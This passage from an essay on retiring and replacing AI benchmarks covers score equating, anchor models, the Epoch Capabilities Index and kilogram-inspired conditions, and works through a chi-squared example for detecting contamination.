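where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's rank on one test and its rank on the other. It is 1 when the orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Four models had scores on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro by April 2026, and the last two swapped places. Σd² is therefore 2 and ρ is 0.8. That sounds high, but four models in random order would reach 0.8 or more one time in six.

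A rank correlation also does not measure the size of the gaps between models. If a leak raises the top model's score by ten points, the order and ρ stay the same.

Linear equating compares the scores themselves. Testing agencies use it when two versions of an exam differ in difficulty. They treat two scores as equivalent if they are the same number of standard deviations from the mean of the same group:

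(x − μₓ)/σₓ = (y − μᵧ)/σᵧ.

Solving for x converts a score y on the new test to the scale of the old one:

x = μₓ + (σₓ/σᵧ)(y − μᵧ).

Suppose a group of models averages 70% on the old test with a standard deviation of 10 points, and 45% on the new one with a standard deviation of 15. A score of 60% on the new test is one standard deviation above the mean, so it is equivalent to 80% on the old one.

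The formula produces a result for any pair of tests, even a spelling test and a driving test. Testing specialists therefore reserve the word "equating" for tests of the same skill with similar reliability. For tests that only overlap, they use weaker terms such as "concordance", meaning that scores correspond within a particular group but aren't interchangeable. Most pairs of AI benchmarks can be linked only in this weaker sense.

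A straight-line conversion also fails near the top and bottom of a test. If three models score 98%, 99% and 99% on a saturated benchmark, no formula can recover the differences between them. A successor is usually harder than the test it replaces, so the scores that link the two come from mid-range models. For the best models, which people care about most, the conversion is an extrapolation.

### Anchor items and anchor models

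Students usually take only one version of an exam, and the students who take next year's version may be stronger. Testing agencies therefore put some of the same questions, called anchor items, in both versions. If the new group does better on the anchors, it is probably stronger, and the agency can separate that from a change in the exam's difficulty. *Sequential generalized kernel equating* (2026) presents a method for a harder case, with several versions, groups of different ability, and different background information about each group.

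An anchor is useful only if its difficulty hasn't changed. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes a way to check this for benchmarks translated from English. Its anchors are the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varies least between languages, and it uses them to align the two difficulty scales. It then tests each remaining question for a shift that the overall difference in difficulty can't explain. The 203 unchanged FrontierMath problems could similarly serve as anchors. For a public benchmark, however, old questions are the most likely to have leaked. If models have memorised the anchors, the new questions will look harder than they are.

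AI researchers can give every question to every model, which exam boards can rarely do with students. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses the models to link sets of questions, an approach that testing specialists call common-person linking. A model whose parameters no longer change doesn't learn from the first test or tire before the second, as a student would, so a researcher can run it on a new benchmark years later. Open models suit this best because anyone can keep a copy after the developer stops offering them.

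### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Few models have taken every benchmark, but many pairs of benchmarks have some models in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this overlap to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The S-shaped curve flattens near 0 and 100%, so it suits a benchmark close to saturation better than a straight line does. Ho and colleagues found the values of C, D and α that best fit all 1,324 scores together. They left out models with three or fewer benchmark scores because such models link the benchmarks too weakly.

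Adding the same number to every capability C and difficulty D would leave the predictions unchanged, so the scale needs a fixed point. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. This large difference in capability produces only a ten-point gap on an easy test, so a harder test is needed to measure it well.

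The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same method to newer data and now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to its *FAQ*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 held the record in early November 2026, at 174. Epoch AI also converts index values back into expected scores on each benchmark, so a user can compare a new model with results from an older test. Anthropic used a scale of this kind to evaluate Claude Mythos Preview, according to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

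Old benchmarks remain useful in such an index. GSM8K, MMLU and WinoGrande are still included because they connect older models with newer ones. SWE-bench Verified is also still included, despite its faults. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, tested the value of keeping more benchmarks. They collected 5,371 developer-published scores on 148 benchmarks and fitted a similar curve to each benchmark. They hid some benchmarks and used the rest to predict how models ranked on them. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.804 with ten selected benchmarks and 0.839 with all the available ones (95% interval for the gain: 0.018 to 0.052).

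That is a modest gain, and it can't all be attributed to the old tests, because the larger pool also covered more subjects. A simpler method without the curves predicted slightly better still. The result is stronger evidence for keeping the old scores than for any particular formula for combining them.

A combined scale has two weaknesses as a reference. Epoch AI refits all the values together, so a model's index can change when new data arrive, even if nobody has retested the model. Leaked questions also affect the scale. If several models have memorised much of GSM8K, the fit will overestimate their capability or underestimate GSM8K's difficulty.

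### Conditions adapted from the kilogram

Several groups have applied metrology to AI evaluation. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025) treats a classifier's output as a measurement with an uncertainty, which can form one link in a chain of calibrations. *Reality Check* (2025) presents metrology as the basis for estimating the random and systematic errors of AI tests. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) has a section on metrology for assessing AI risks, which describes current methods as lacking standardisation, repeatability and precision.

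These works are about measuring AI systems well in general. The right-hand column of the table below is a new proposal for replacing one benchmark with another. It adapts the CCM's 2013 conditions and the BIPM's later use of the old mass unit as a link. No standards body has reviewed the proposal, and nobody has tried it.

| For the kilogram | Proposed for a benchmark |
| --- | --- |
| Three consistent experiments, including both methods | Three successors, built by at least two methods, that pass a chi-squared test chosen in advance |
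| Limits on uncertainty | Uncertainties small enough to show the differences that people will act on |
| A direct comparison with the prototype | At least eight models run on the old test and on every successor |
| Procedures tested in advance | Audited questions, and scores that a second organisation can reproduce |
| The as-maintained unit kept as a link | The old test kept and run on a few new models each year |

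Successors count as different methods only if they are unlikely to share a fault. SWE-bench Pro was too similar in design to SWE-bench Verified to be a good check on it. For programming, the three successors might be a set of new tasks with new tests, a set that experts grade by reading the code, and a set that measures whether the finished program works for its users. Counting near-copies in full can distort a ranking. When Lin and Lin listed some benchmarks several times and weighted every entry equally, models moved by 1.95 places on average. Giving less weight to entries with similar descriptions reduced this to 0.63. But two benchmarks can have different descriptions and the same faulty grader, so someone still has to check how each was made.

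The limit on uncertainty should depend on how people use the scores. To distinguish two models 3 points apart at the 95% level, each score needs a standard uncertainty of about 1.1 points if the results are independent. For scores near 50%, that takes about 2,100 questions. Epoch AI already runs most models several times on each benchmark and shows the standard error, though many developers still publish a single figure.

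The models that link the tests need to cover a wide range of ability without bunching at the top of the old test. As many as possible should have finished training before the old questions were published, because equating carries the old scale's faults over to the successors. If leaks have raised every linking model's score by 9 points, all the converted scores will be 9 points too high, and comparing the successors will not reveal the error because they all share it. Comparing three successors on k models leaves 2k − 4 degrees of freedom for the chi-squared test, so eight models give 12 and three give only 2.

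Scoring procedures need their own check because the software around a model, called a scaffold, can change its score as much as a new version of the model does. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold alone changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. A benchmark's maintainers could copy the 2016 pilot study by having two organisations run the same models separately and compare results before either announces a successor. Epoch AI has done part of this for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, by testing whether developers' scores are consistent with its repeated runs. An audit of the questions should include some that models pass as well as those they fail.

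### A worked example

In this invented example, eight models have scores on an old benchmark and three new ones, A, B and C. Each new benchmark has 1,000 questions. All scores are percentages, and the number after each arrow is the score converted to the old benchmark's scale.

| Model | Old | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51 | 25 → 53.2 | 17 → 51.3 | 28 → 51.5 |
| 2 | 60 | 30 → 57.4 | 26 → 58.6 | 37 → 59.1 |
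| 3 | 62 | 35 → 61.6 | 33 → 64.3 | 41 → 62.4 |
| 4 | 67 | 42 → 67.5 | 35 → 65.9 | 46 → 66.6 |
| 5 | 72 | 49 → 73.4 | 43 → 72.4 | 55 → 74.2 |
| 6 | 79 | 52 → 75.9 | 50 → 78.1 | 58 → 76.7 |
| 7 | 82 | 61 → 83.4 | 54 → 81.4 | 63 → 80.9 |
| 8 | 87 | 66 → 87.6 | 62 → 87.9 | 72 → 88.5 |
| Mean | 70 | 45 | 40 | 50 |
| Standard deviation | 11.5 | 13.7 | 14.1 | 13.7 |

Model 1's score on A, for instance, becomes 70 + (11.5/13.7) × (25 − 45), or 53.2. With 1,000 questions, each new score has a standard uncertainty of about 1.5 points. The conversion multiplies this uncertainty by the same factor, 11.5/13.7, which reduces it to about 1.25 points.

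Each converted score contributes one term to χ², which is its distance from the average of that model's three converted scores, divided by 1.25 and squared. Model 3 averages 62.8, and its three terms are 0.9, 1.5 and 0.1. The terms for all eight models add up to a χ² of 10.8. The 24 converted scores leave 12 degrees of freedom after subtracting eight for the averages and four for the conversion, which has already matched the means and spreads of the three tests. The usual cutoff for 12 degrees of freedom is 21.0, so the three successors pass.

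The new scores also agree with the old ones. The largest gap between an old score and the new average is 2.1 points (model 6), about one standard uncertainty of the difference.

Suppose model 8's developer had trained it on questions much like those in C, and it scored 82% on C instead of 72%. The mean of C rises to 51.25 and its standard deviation to 15.9, which changes every converted score on C. Model 8's becomes 92.2, compared with about 88 on A and B. χ² rises to 26.7, so the successors fail. The rank correlation between any two of the tests is still exactly 1, so comparing only the order of the models would not reveal the problem.

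The failure doesn't clearly identify model 8 as the cause. Model 7 contributes 7.9 to χ², nearly as much as model 8's 8.4, although nothing about model 7 has changed. Model 8's inflated score on C stretched the scale of C and lowered model 7's converted score from 80.9 to 78.5. The problem is much easier to see when only the other seven models are used to set the conversion, because model 8 then gets 88.0 on A, 88.6 on B and 98.4 on C. This is a good reason to choose the linking models beforehand and to leave out any whose training data are in doubt.

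The test isn't very sensitive either. If the training had raised model 8's score on C by five points instead of ten, χ² would have been 16.3 and all three benchmarks would have passed. Detecting errors of that size requires more questions, and adding more models would not make up for having too few.

### Where the comparison with the kilogram fails

A Kibble balance and a silicon sphere measure the same quantity, so if they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Two benchmarks can disagree without either being wrong, because ability is not one quantity. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their single-number scale simplifies ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than the scale predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence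 that Anthropic and Google train for different strengths. Model 8 in the example could likewise be better at whatever C measures.

The reply is to use the conditions only for narrower claims. They make sense for three tests of fixing bugs in existing software, but not for three tests of intelligence. Even then, a failed chi-squared test should lead to an investigation rather than an automatic rejection. If the disagreement reflects a real difference in skill, the maintainers can report two scores instead of one. If the three benchmarks agree, they measure something in common, but that might still be skill at taking tests. Well-tested physics ties the two methods for the kilogram to the Planck constant, but no comparable theory connects a benchmark score to ability.

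The kilogram and a benchmark also differ in their need for continuity. Users of the kilogram wanted the new unit to match the prototype even if its mass had drifted since 1889. If leaked questions have inflated a benchmark's scores, its users should want the replacement to correct them. Requiring the new scores to agree with the old ones therefore makes sense only for models that weren't trained on the old test's questions. For other models, a gap between the two scores may be the best evidence that the benchmark needed replacing.

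Cylinders wear, but nobody gains by making one look heavier, whereas developers gain from high benchmark scores. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of about 100 studies, lists gaming and misaligned incentives among the systemic flaws of benchmarking, and San Joaquin and colleagues mention a version of Meta's Llama 4 that the company had tuned for conversational benchmarks. Three successors that agree today may disagree in a year, once developers have started training for one of them. Keeping at least one of the three private would help, and so would repeating the comparison at regular intervals, as the BIPM does. The linking models also offer some protection because their training is over and they can't adapt to a new test. A newer model that does unusually well on only one successor will stand out against them.

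Nobody in AI has the CGPM's authority to retire a standard for everyone. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that the European Union's AI Office could publish lists of deprecated benchmarks for safety-critical abilities. In October 2026 Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, an auditing programme that Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. Two weeks later, in the same publication, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported four new verdicts, one "Verified" and three "Flawed", and said that four other benchmarks had too little public information to judge. Epoch AI has interests of its own, since OpenAI funded its FrontierMath benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. MLPerf, a set of tests of how fast computers run AI models, shows that an industry group can at least agree on written rules and a review committee.

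The lack of an authority hinders getting everyone to switch benchmarks more than it hinders collecting good evidence. The CGPM's vote made every country change on the same day, but it did not make the experiments agree. When they didn't, the CCM softened its own condition in 2017. A few large developers and evaluators could publish their conditions for retiring a benchmark before running the comparison, so that anyone could check whether they had kept to them.

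### Withdrawing a test before naming its successor

Strict conditions take time to meet, and people keep using a bad measure in the meantime. The redefinition of the kilogram took 14 years from the CCM's first list of conditions. The best score on SWE-bench Pro more than tripled in eight months, so a benchmark could saturate before its successors had qualified. In slides for the EvalEval Coalition (2026), Akhtar and Reuel warn that a saturated benchmark with known faults can make people falsely confident that a question about AI capabilities is settled. They consider benchmark lists in laws and policies especially vulnerable, because officials often can't update them as fast as the benchmarks go stale.

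Most of the work of redefining the kilogram went into making the experiments precise enough. Running eight models on four existing benchmarks is much quicker. Writing successors by different methods and auditing their questions is slow, but a faulty test can be retired before that work is finished.

Withdrawing a benchmark and naming its successor require different evidence. One careful audit can justify withdrawal by showing that the benchmark's scores no longer mean what people take them to mean. Naming a successor requires evidence that the new test is sound. OpenAI made both decisions in one announcement in February 2026. It recommended SWE-bench Pro without publishing an audit of its tests, and had to retract the recommendation in July. Epoch AI warned users about FrontierMath a month before the corrected version came out, so they knew in the meantime that the scores were unreliable.

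Withdrawing the prototype before governments had a new definition would have left the kilogram undefined. Most users of a benchmark, however, can do without an official score for a few months, except companies and regulators whose safety rules refer to one. During the gap, these companies and regulators could run all the candidate successors and act on the most worrying score. They would sometimes take precautions that a better test would later show to be unnecessary.
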